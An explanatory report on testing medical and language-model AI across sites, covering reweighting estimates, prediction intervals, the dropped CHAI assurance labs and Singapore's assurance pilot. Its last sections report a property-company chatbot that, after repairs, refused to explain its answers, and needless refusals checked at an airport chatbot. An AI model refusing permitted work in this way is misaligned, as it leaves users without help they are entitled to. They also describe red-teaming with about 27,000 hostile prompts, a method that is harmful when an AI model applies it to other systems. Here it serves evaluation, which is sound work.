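A hospital that cannot run a model may still be able to publish a table of its patients' characteristics. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) uses such a table to estimate how well the model would perform there. The method weights patients from an accessible database so that their weighted averages match the hospital's, then calculates the model's performance on the weighted group.

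Suppose half the patients in the accessible database are over 75, and a model is right for 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones, so its accuracy in that database is 80%. The hospital reports that 80% of its patients are over 75. Each older patient then gets a weight of 1.6 and each younger one a weight of 0.4, and the estimated accuracy at the hospital is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%.

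When there are many characteristics, countless sets of weights can match the same averages. El-Hay and Yanover choose the set closest to equal weights, which changes the original data as little as possible. They can estimate AUROC the same way they estimate accuracy.

The method depends on two assumptions. First, the accessible database must contain every kind of patient the hospital has, because weighting can't add missing patients. Clear violations are easy to detect, because no weights will match the hospital's averages if it treats people with kidney failure and the database has none. Second, the hospital's patients must resemble the closest match, which nobody can check from averages alone. If half the patients are over 75 and half have diabetes, these could be the same people or entirely different people.

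In El-Hay and Yanover's simulations, the AUROC fell by about 0.11 between the original data and the new setting. Their estimate of the new AUROC was off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between characteristics were similar in both places, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly. Even the larger error was much smaller than the error from assuming no change.

El-Hay and Yanover also tried to reproduce the results of Reps and colleagues from the published tables, using records from British general practices. For ATRIA among women of all ages, the estimate's confidence interval overlapped the measured AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the measured AUROC than the unadjusted British result was. The two studies measured slightly different outcomes, because general practices record fatal strokes poorly and El-Hay and Yanover had to count deaths as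 well as strokes.

Reweighting accounts only for differences that appear in the table. A new scanner, a different labelling habit or ward staff who ignore alerts would not change the average age or the rate of diabetes. The similarity method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues can examine subgroups in more detail, but it needs individual records from the new hospital. The estimate from averages is most useful as a low-effort first screen for choosing which hospitals should run the full test.

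### The chance of including a site that fails

If a fraction p of all sites has a certain failure, a randomly chosen site is free of it with probability 1 − p. The chance that k randomly chosen sites include at least one with the failure is therefore:

chance of including a failing site = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of sites with the failure | Chance with 5 sites | Chance with 32 sites | Sites needed for a 95% chance |
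|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 97% | 29 |
| 3% | 14% | 62% | 99 |
| 1% | 5% | 28% | 299 |

A test at five sites will usually reveal a problem that affects a quarter of hospitals, but will miss one that affects a tenth more often than not. A test with 32 institutions, like the brain tumour competition, would probably detect the less common problem if its sites were a random sample.

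The formula assumes that a test always detects a failure when the site has one, which small sites often can't guarantee. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting the failure, the share of sites where a test would reveal it falls from 10% to 5%, and the number of sites needed rises from 29 to 59.

### Predicting the score at the next hospital

A deployer may care less about rare failures than about the score to expect at its own site. Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way to combine results, assumes that each site has its own true score. The variance of these true scores around their average is called the between-site variance, or τ² (tau squared). Testing more patients at a site reduces the sampling error in its measured score but does not reduce τ².

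To separate the two, organisers need both the score from each site and the variance of that score, as *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* explains. A site can estimate this variance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own patients, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. A shared testbed can build this into its scoring software.

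The 95% prediction interval is the range likely to contain the true score at a new site:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, commonly with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k sites. It is larger when there are few sites, because they give a poor estimate of τ². It is 4.30 for four sites and approaches 1.96 as the number of sites grows.

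The four health systems that tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it is better to calculate on the log-odds scale, ln(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)), and convert back at the end:

1. The four values become 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44. Their average is 1.97, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88.
2. Their variance is 0.179. Sampling error accounts for only about 0.001 of this, so τ² is about 0.178.
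3. The squared standard error of the average is 0.179 ÷ 4, or about 0.045.
4. The interval is 1.97 ± 4.30 × √(0.178 + 0.045), or −0.06 to 4.00.
5. Converted back, this is an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.98.

Even with data from 227,091 encounters, the prediction interval for a fifth health system runs from no better than guessing to nearly perfect. Some statisticians use k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of health systems already tested. This narrows the interval to 0.62 to 0.97, which is still too wide to guide a purchase. The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, about 0.79 to 0.93, but it does not describe the performance any one hospital should expect.

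More sites would help up to a point. In the next table, additional health systems are assumed to have the same average and spread as the first four.

| Number of sites | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.76 to 0.94 |

Most of the reduction in the interval's width comes from the first ten sites. The remaining width reflects real differences between hospitals, and only a test at the new hospital can reduce it. Finding a failure that affects a tenth of hospitals takes about 30 sites. The interval also depends on the assumption that true scores follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and a hospital with a faulty data feed may score far outside the interval.

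*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) shows the same contrast in a larger collection of results. It combined 34 reports and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 but a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The reports cover different models, definitions and settings, so the wider range applies to sepsis prediction in general rather than to any one product.

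Calibration can vary even more. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for blood clots in the leg, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Its average calibration was almost perfect, with 1.02 cases predicted for every case that occurred (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.32). If the studies had about equal weight in that average, the prediction interval for a new setting would run from about 0.4 to more than 2.5, so the model could predict fewer than half the real number of cases or more than twice as many.

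The same distinction applies to questions in a benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population those questions represent. The confidence interval is wider for accuracy on the population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. Adding questions to a benchmark narrows that interval but does not replace testing at more sites, because all the questions may come from one place.

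### False alarms and false reassurance

Testing many sites creates a risk of finding problems that don't exist. Suppose a model works equally well at 32 sites, and the organisers compare each with the expected score using a 5% significance level. They should expect 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 81% if the tests are independent. Focusing on the worst site carries the same risk. If the true AUROC is 0.80 everywhere and each site measures it with a standard error of 0.03, the lowest of the 32 results will typically be about 0.74 and the highest about 0.86.

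One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of sites, which gives about 0.16% for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each site then needs about twice as many cases to detect the same real failure. Another is to retest the flagged sites on new patients. At the 5% level, only about 0.08 of the original 1.6 false alarms would recur.

The opposite mistake is to be too reassured by a test with no failures. If failures occur at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

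Suppose 20 sites run 150 trials each and none records a failure. If all the sites share one failure rate, the 3,000 trials put its upper limit at 0.1%. But if the rates differ, each site has only its own 150 trials, and the upper limit for any single site is 2%. A site with a true rate of 1%, ten times the pooled limit, would still have a 22% chance of recording no failures.

The clean record is even weaker evidence about sites outside the test. Even if 150 trials were always enough to reveal a faulty site, up to 14% of all sites could still have the fault after a test of 20 random sites found none.

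### Sites that volunteer

All these calculations treat the tested sites as a random sample, but hospitals join such projects because they have the staff, the data and an interest in research. Several researchers in the stroke study worked at institutions that supplied its data. Wong and colleagues studied four of the 95 health organisations using version 2, and each of the four could analyse its own records. The three California hospitals in the lung disease study belong to one university and all use Epic's software, so a problem with another company's records could not have appeared there.

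Public data create a similar bias. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that only 84 of 572 studies of AI in intensive care included external validation. Of these, 77 used American data and 67 used MIMIC, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital, to build or test their models. Running more tests on MIMIC does not increase the number of sites sampled.

Relying on volunteers can make a test much more likely to miss a failure. Suppose 20% of hospitals have a certain failure, and those hospitals are a third as likely to volunteer as the others, perhaps because they have fewer technical staff. Only about 8% of volunteers would have the failure. Ten randomly chosen hospitals would include at least one with the failure 89% of the time, compared with 55% for ten volunteers. If no hospital with the failure ever volunteers, adding more volunteers will not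 reveal it.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since a hospital that already suspects a problem may be more eager to join. Organisers can limit both effects by listing the hospitals that use a model, grouping them by size, location and record software, and inviting a random selection from each group. They would probably have to pay for the work at smaller hospitals. A rural hospital without a data team, for example, may be the most expensive site to include but also the most informative. Organisers should also publish how many hospitals refused.

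## The American plan for health AI assurance labs and why it was dropped

Rural hospitals without a data team can rarely test AI models themselves. In late 2023, a group of American researchers and officials proposed a national network of laboratories that would test medical AI for all hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, promoted the plan for more than a year and then dropped it.

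### What the labs were meant to do

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) argued that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate medical AI objectively. Researchers had tested many models, but each study used its own criteria, which made the results hard to compare. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the proposal also covered models outside federal regulation, such as those for billing and scheduling. Two of the nine authors were federal officials: Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT.

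Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* quotes the proposal's description of several levels of testing. A lab could measure a model's accuracy and bias for a particular use, or break the results down by patient group. It could also study how staff worked with the model, and simulate what would happen if a hospital with limited staff acted on the output. That last kind of test might have exposed the problem at Penda Health's clinics, where clinicians often did not use good advice. The labs would also monitor models already in use, and a national registry would publish the labs' reports. Shah and colleagues advised starting with a few labs that tried different approaches.

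CHAI's version was more ambitious. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that in March 2024 CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, who also co-wrote the proposal, expected about 30 labs to open within the year. Each lab would hold data from its own part of the country. A hospital in a large city with mostly Black patients could look for results from a lab with data from similar patients. CHAI would certify the labs after checking their data, their expertise and their ability to protect a developer's code.

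Thirty was a reasonable number. If a failure affects a tenth of all hospitals, thirty randomly chosen hospitals would very probably include one that has it. But the likely hosts were large medical centres and AI companies, which are far from a random sample. Matching a lab to a hospital by region or ethnicity deals only with differences between patients, because the lab would still have its own scanners, labelling habits and staff.

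### Who would submit a model, and who would pay

In October 2024 about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the labs would work. They agreed on one case, where a developer might want a test before FDA review and would pay for it.

The other cases were harder. If a hospital wanted a product tested before buying it, some participants thought the hospital should pay because it already paid for its own trials. Others thought the developer should pay, although it might then expect approval in return and could add the cost to its price. One doctor suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share growing over time. Nobody knew whether Duke, Mayo or Stanford would submit models they had built for their own patients.

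Another difficulty was the range of products, which one participant compared to a microwave, a boat and an aeroplane. A lab with the expertise to test one kind of imaging model thoroughly might not find enough customers to survive, but if it tested everything, it might do so superficially. CHAI's members were still discussing these questions while Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

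### A lab without a model to test

CHAI certified its first partnership in late May 2025. Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied patient data, and the company BeeKeeperAI supplied a secure platform for running developers' models on those data. The first task was to test models for chronic heart failure.

The arrangement resembled the labs in the original plan, but it could not test a product on the records of a hospital thinking of buying it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that such a hospital would have to find its own way to test locally. The developer would pay, and could decide whether and when to publish the results in CHAI's registry. Van Calster and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in medical journals. They think journals that require an external validation may encourage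 researchers to report a favourable result from a single setting.

No developer had a model being tested or waiting to be tested. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, explained that many start-ups were less ready than they claimed. Others, he said, were already selling their products, and another validation "could create waves for them".

### Competing explanations

Anderson says that the idea of assurance labs had collapsed by early 2025, although CHAI announced no change until June. That month Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead", and told Fierce Healthcare that the change was a matter of naming. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson calls the labs a misstep. CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses cared most about testing AI before purchase, but they turned out to care more about monitoring it afterward.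 One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told Anderson that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI therefore turned to companies that help hospitals monitor the AI they already use.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The original plan already included monitoring, so greater demand for it did not by itself require CHAI to drop the labs. But an outside lab is poorly suited to monitoring, which requires the hospital's current records rather than the lab's stored data. Anderson's main example came from a hospital rich enough to run its own tests, so it is weak evidence of what smaller hospitals wanted, and they had the most to gain from the labs.

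The lack of customers in May 2025 suggests that payment and incentives were at least as important. The data and the platform were ready, but a developer whose product was already selling had little to gain from a good result and much to lose from a bad one. Hospitals could have refused to buy untested products or paid for the tests themselves, but every hospital can use a result once it is public, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. This evidence is limited because it comes from one partnership on its opening day, and a later rule or demand from buyers might have brought developers in.

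Developers also worried about intellectual property, especially if a lab belonged to a medical centre that built competing models. Secure platforms such as BeeKeeperAI's reduce the risk that a lab will copy a model, but a competitor that runs the test and sees the results can still learn where the model is weak.

Small companies also feared **control by large ones**. Critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, argued that CHAI's leadership was too close to Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, which could use the labs to keep new companies out of the market. CHAI replied that its largest members would not test their smaller competitors' products, and Anderson denies that CHAI ever meant to be a gatekeeper. The first partnership shows why some critics were not reassured, because Mount Sinai both supplied data for testing and was an investor in BeeKeeperAI. Disclosing such interests, as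 CHAI's certification rules required, does not remove them.

**Federal opposition** came in two stages. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress objected to the FDA's role in CHAI, and Tazbaz and Tripathi left its board the next month. The Biden administration still supported the idea. Days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services published a plan that raised the possibility of federal rules to encourage nationwide testing. In October 2025 two senior Trump administration health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, publicly accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

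The October attack cannot have caused a decision that CHAI had made months earlier. The change of government might have contributed, because it removed the most likely source of a rule that would have sent developers to the labs. No source confirms this, and Anderson believed relations with the new administration were good at the time.

An executive who had worked closely with CHAI blamed its management, saying CHAI had rushed to define products before its members agreed on their goals. The executive spoke anonymously, but the record supports part of the criticism, since CHAI had promised working labs before settling who would use or pay for them.

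### Whether local tests should replace shared ones

Even a well-funded network would have faced an objection in principle. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that a good result on outside data doesn't establish that a model is reliable or useful elsewhere. Researchers tend to choose outside datasets that are available rather than ones that represent the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a particular hospital works, so Youssef and colleagues would question how a model that predicts readmission could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

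They propose that every hospital instead test a model for itself, repeatedly:

1. The hospital runs the model on its past records.
2. It runs the model silently on current patients, without showing staff the output, and compares the predictions with what happens.
3. It adjusts the model using data from the silent period.
4. It repeats the test at intervals once the model is in use.

Recurring tests would detect changes such as the software upgrade in Aberdeen, which no test before release could have found. But a hospital that adjusts a model needs new cases to test the new version fairly. Youssef and colleagues also value local testing because it can show how staff respond to a model. A silent run cannot show this, so the hospital learns how staff respond only when the model goes live.

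Two of the six authors, Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, also signed the proposal for assurance labs, which appeared online two months later. The two papers are compatible if a lab's result is only a first screen and the labs also help monitor models in the hospitals that use them. The partnership CHAI certified offered only the first screen.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no prediction model is ever simply "validated", but they want more studies across many sites as well as a local study before use. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The number of deaths in a new group could be from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. No single hospital could have discovered how widely the results varied,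 but each hospital would still need a local study to find out where in the range it fell.

A multi-site test can therefore help a hospital decide how much local testing it needs. If a model's results barely differ across many varied hospitals, a brief check of its alert rate may be enough at first. If the results differ as much as the COVID-19 model's did, the hospital should do a full study.

The hospital also has to repeat the check. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, models that predicted kidney injury were built on American veterans' records from 2003. They kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to 2012 but increasingly overestimated the risk, as EuroSCORE did.

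More recent reviews take similar positions. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that will use a model only on its own patients can start with local tests, while a model meant for other hospitals also needs testing across institutions. *From bedside to bench* agrees that external validation must be repeated as patients and care change, but notes difficulties in testing a model already in use. For example, an alert can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, which makes a correct alert look false.

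### What hospitals can afford

Defenders of shared labs reply that most hospitals cannot do all this alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarises the original proposal's argument that the quality of testing will vary with hospitals' means unless they have a "shared resource". In the survey mentioned earlier, 39% of the hospitals that used predictive models did not check the models' accuracy on their own patients. Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, describes health IT budgets as "anemic". Blum, whose company BeeKeeperAI sells an alternative, considers it very hard, if not impossible, for a hospital to evaluate models independently.

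The reported costs support part of this argument. If, for illustration, "millions" for "a handful" of models means $2 million a year for five, each model costs $400,000 a year to oversee, and a hospital with 100 AI tools would need $40 million a year. Oversight includes more than testing, but even a rich hospital could not expand this arrangement very far. Blum said that under the shared alternative, a straightforward model could finish in a week or two and that this was "not particularly expensive", but did not give a price.

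The two costs cover different services, because the shared test would leave each hospital to find its own threshold. A third option is for hospitals to share the methods but test on their own data. How much this saves depends on which part of the work is expensive. Suppose 30 hospitals want to test a model. In one scenario, designing the test and writing the software costs $100,000, and preparing and labelling one hospital's cases costs $20,000. In the other, these amounts are swapped.

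| | Every hospital works alone | Shared methods, local data | One central test at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive design, cheap local data | $3.6 million | $0.7 million | $0.12 million |
| Cheap design, expensive local data | $3.6 million | $3.02 million | $0.12 million |

A sepsis model is closer to the first case, because a program can identify most sepsis cases from the records. A brain tumour model is closer to the second, because an expert has to outline every tumour. The cost of testing alone is therefore a strong reason for hospitals to share definitions and software. It is a reason to replace local data with a lab's data only where local labels are expensive, and even then the hospital gives up information about its own patients.

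Small hospitals also have too few patients, which more money would not change. A hospital that sees 40 cases of a condition a year needs two and a half to five years to collect the 100 to 200 cases that statisticians recommend. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on results from elsewhere, but it can use its own data to watch for large changes in the number of alerts.

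### A Dutch comparison of commercial products

Researchers in the Netherlands have shown that a smaller shared test can work. For Project AIR, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues tested nine products on X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals (*Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, 2024). Seven of the products look for lung nodules, and two estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray.

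The team tested the nodule products on chest X-rays from 386 patients. A chest radiologist used CT scans, which show nodules more clearly, to determine which patients had one. Seventeen human readers with varying experience also assessed a random sample of 140 X-rays, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Four of the products did better, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three showed no clear difference from the readers. The two bone-age products, tested on 326 children, had typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 years for human readers.

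This helps hospitals choose a product, because all the products were tested on the same images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* cites a review that found no scientific evidence of performance for two thirds of AI products with European clearance. The researchers keep the test images confidential so they can reuse them. *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (Besouw, 2024) announced that a second round, for new and updated nodule products, was starting in September 2024.

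However, Project AIR is a pooled test set, so it does not replace a local test. Its chest X-ray set averages only 55 patients per hospital, too few to measure a product's performance at each one. An AUROC also does not test the product's threshold. A later study of a different product suggests that a pooled score can hide a weakness. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports an overall sensitivity of 80% to 86% at the three hospitals, but sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one and 91% to 94% at the others.

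Participation was voluntary, and only nine of the 17 eligible products took part. Developers who expected a poor result may have stayed away, just as they could have avoided CHAI's labs. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think radiology departments might one day require such tests before buying a product.

The Dutch have also tried another way to pay for AI. NVvR, the Dutch association of radiologists, observes that a radiology department bears the cost of AI while the benefits often go to other parts of the health system. In February 2025, five hospitals began piloting a shared national system for running imaging AI, with money from the country's health insurers, according to contextflow's *AI in practice* (2025). The pilot is mainly meant to make AI available rather than to test it. But insurers might also have reason to pay for testing, since they cover patients at many hospitals and pay for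 some of the treatment that follows a wrong result.

### A state-backed base in Zhejiang

China has combined data, testing and access to hospitals in a national pilot base for medical AI, which opened in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, in December 2025. Lin (2026) reports in *从实验室到诊室，医学AI要过几道关* that by August 2026 the base had collected more than 40 billion health records and built 51 datasets for training and testing models. The provincial health commission promises companies computing power, data, places to test and funding.

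The base's central test, MedAIBench, has 22 sets of tasks covering five broad abilities. Nearly 300 senior hospital specialists from 64 clinical fields helped create it, and the base has used it to test 67 large models from China and abroad. The base also helps companies find hospitals to try their products in. One company applied through the base's website and reached agreements with five hospitals to see how its product suited different departments and doctors' habits.

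In principle this combination deals with two problems that CHAI left unsolved, because the state helps fund the work and a company can move from a common test to trials in real hospitals. But Lin's article, from a provincial newspaper, gives no scores for the 67 models and no results from the five hospitals, so there is no evidence yet on whether the hospital trials found failures that MedAIBench had missed. The base also offers a medical language model that it developed, so it has an interest in how competing models perform.

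### American efforts in late 2026

CHAI now does other work. In July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies try generative AI and write guides for others, with software licences donated by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). The National Institutes of Health has adopted the term "assurance lab", but the lab that NIH (2026) recommends would serve researchers rather than hospitals choosing products.

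The closest successor to CHAI's plan is a lab, now called AI TORCH, that the American Heart Association announced in October 2025 with Dandelion Health, a data company. It tests models for heart disease and related conditions, and the developer pays. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* (2025) explains that Dandelion can select patients from its own data who resemble those of a particular hospital. This gives a small hospital a better estimate than a national average would, but it has the same weakness as the reweighting method described earlier, because matching patients does not account for the hospital's equipment and routines.

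A July 2026 report from the lab is an example of what a developer may choose to publicise. Ultromics, which makes a model that detects a type of heart failure on ultrasound, announced that the model could have found the condition an average of 263 days earlier in patients whose diagnosis was late. The report also estimated that early treatment could save 477 lives per 10,000 patients over five years. These are modelled benefits, and *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (2026), the announcement in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, includes no sensitivity, false-alert rate or comparison between hospitals. The association's investment arm, which operates separately from the lab, has invested in Ultromics.

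In another project, Duke University's clinical research institute (DCRI, 2026) leads a group of health systems that will introduce and evaluate AI agents for heart failure care. These agents carry out several steps of a task themselves. The project could provide evidence from daily use, which tests on stored records lack.

Meanwhile, several states have set up sandboxes, in which a company may try a product on real patients under state supervision and with some rules relaxed. There is no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI, and 22 states passed 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). In Utah's trial, an AI system from the company Doctronic helps renew prescriptions, and a licensed practitioner authorises every request in the first phase. In April the state's medical licensing board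 recommended suspending the trial because it believes renewing a prescription requires a new clinical assessment.

Utah added three more pilots to its programme in October, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The programme now covers acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth. It also involves outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

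A sandbox can show how patients and staff use a product, which the assurance labs would have found difficult. But it usually tests one product under one state's rules. Unless states agree on what to measure, a hospital in Ohio will not know how to apply a result from Utah. As long as a practitioner authorises every renewal, the pilot can measure how often that person disagrees with the AI, but not what would happen if nobody checked. Anderson now sees state sandboxes as a possible source of evidence. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson says the lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy.

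The federal government has also started to look at AI devices already in use. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and has extended its system for reporting device problems to cover AI. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

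Problem reports alone cannot show how often a device fails, because staff report only the failures they notice and nobody counts the uses that went well. Measuring performance over time could fill that gap if the hospitals use the same definitions and record each device's software version. It is still unclear who will pay the hospitals for this work.

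## Language-model applications tested by the organisations that use them

A mammography product is much the same software in every hospital that installs it, apart from its threshold, but an organisation that deploys a language model usually builds it into an application of its own. The organisation writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the organisation's documents and databases, adds filters that block certain questions or answers, and decides which staff see the output. Two banks that rent the same model therefore run different systems, and a test of the model covers only the part they share.

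Suppose two airports use the same model to answer passengers' questions. One airport updates its list of shops every day, while the other still uses last year's list and sends people to shops that have closed. At both airports the model correctly repeats the list it was given, so no test of the model alone would find the fault.

In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the testing company Resaro found that the same model could pass tests for hallucination (stating things that are false or have no source) in one system and fail them in another, depending on how the instructions were written and on the subject. This is only modest evidence that the application around the model matters, because Resaro gives no figures and sells tests of whole applications. *AGILTrust*, a case study of a tool that looks for misinformation in news, recommends testing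 safety filters inside the whole application. Such a test also shows when a filter disrupts the work by causing refusals or empty answers.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed language-model applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places. The deployers included a hospital, several banks and an airport.

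Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff. The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts where the test cases came from. Some applications appear in more than one row.

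| Source of test cases | Applications |
|---|---|
| Simulated use, including rare situations | 10 |
| Cases specific to the application, from past records or written for the test | 9 |
| Deliberate attempts to make the application misbehave | 7 |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 |

Benchmarks were useful for general risks such as offensive content, but not for checking answers drawn from a company's internal documents, because no public benchmark contains those documents. Thirteen of the 17 deployers and their testers had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

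### A hospital's summaries, checked fact by fact

Changi General Hospital had built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and reports on the tissue removed during the procedure. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses an American guideline to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital already scored the application's summaries with an open-source metric but was unsure how far to trust it.

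AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, the tester, replaced the single score with separate checks. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports, along with correct answers prepared by its experts. One script compared each extracted fact and the recommendation with the experts' answers. Another applied the guideline's rules to the extracted facts to check whether the recommendation followed from them.

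Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return if a patient has many polyps or a large one. An application that reports only a few polyps when there are many will still give the right advice if one is large, but the wrong advice if all are small. A test that checked only the final recommendation would miss this error until it included a patient with many small polyps.

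The work took about 30 hours. SoftServe had also planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions but did not do so during the pilot, so some of the application's apparent errors may have been errors in the experts' answers, as in the brain tumour competition. The testers thought that 100 reports could not cover the variety of real ones and suggested validating the application on 1,000.

### Simulated passengers at Changi Airport

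Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) explains how Guardrails AI, an American company, tested it with simulated passengers:

1. Software generated about 100 conversations on each topic, using the airport's own knowledge base.
2. The testers ran these conversations on a copy of the chatbot that had a snapshot of the same knowledge base.
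3. Three automated judges looked for hallucinations, offensive language and needless refusals.
4. People reviewed a sample of the judges' verdicts from every topic.

The hallucination judge split each answer into claims and searched the knowledge base for a source for each one. The refusal judge was necessary because a chatbot could avoid hallucinating by declining every question. Partway through, the testers changed their priorities after seeing recurring patterns in the conversations, which they could not have done with a fixed benchmark.

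A hundred conversations can reveal only fairly common faults. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, 100 of them have a 63% chance of including it. If they include no faults, the true rate could still be about 3%. In the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes that catching a failure with a rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The correct figure is about 92,000, because 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure.

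The failure rate among simulated passengers may also differ from the rate among real ones, because the software determines how often each topic comes up. The airport could correct for this by weighting each topic by how often it appears in the airport's own records of passengers' questions.

Another firm, PRISM Eval, sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured how many steps it took to obtain a harmful answer. No industry standard sets how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations.

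### The sandbox that followed

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation made the pilot a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Deployers and testers can join when they are ready, and the programme also covers AI agents. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

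*CityInsights*, one of the 2026 studies, reports its findings in more detail than the pilot studies did. City Developments Limited, a property company, had built a chatbot that lets managers ask about sales, leases and finances. Knovel Engineering, the tester, asked the chatbot for the same figure in several wordings and checked the answers against the property company's database.

Some wordings produced "unknown" although the database contained the figure. Others gave the same property's average remaining lease as either 0.02 or 0.0177 years. Because 0.0177 rounds to 0.02, this example shows inconsistent precision more than a wrong answer, although *CityInsights* describes the gap as larger than rounding would explain. The "unknown" answers are more serious, because a manager could conclude that the company had no data.

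Knovel also found weaknesses in the controls that determined which staff could see which data. The company fixed these and the inconsistent figures, and Knovel ran the tests again. The fixes worked, but the chatbot, which had previously explained how it reached its answers, now refused to do so. A tester who checked only the repaired faults would have missed this new one. The two rounds took Knovel about 240 hours, and the company's technical team spent about 50 hours on preparation.

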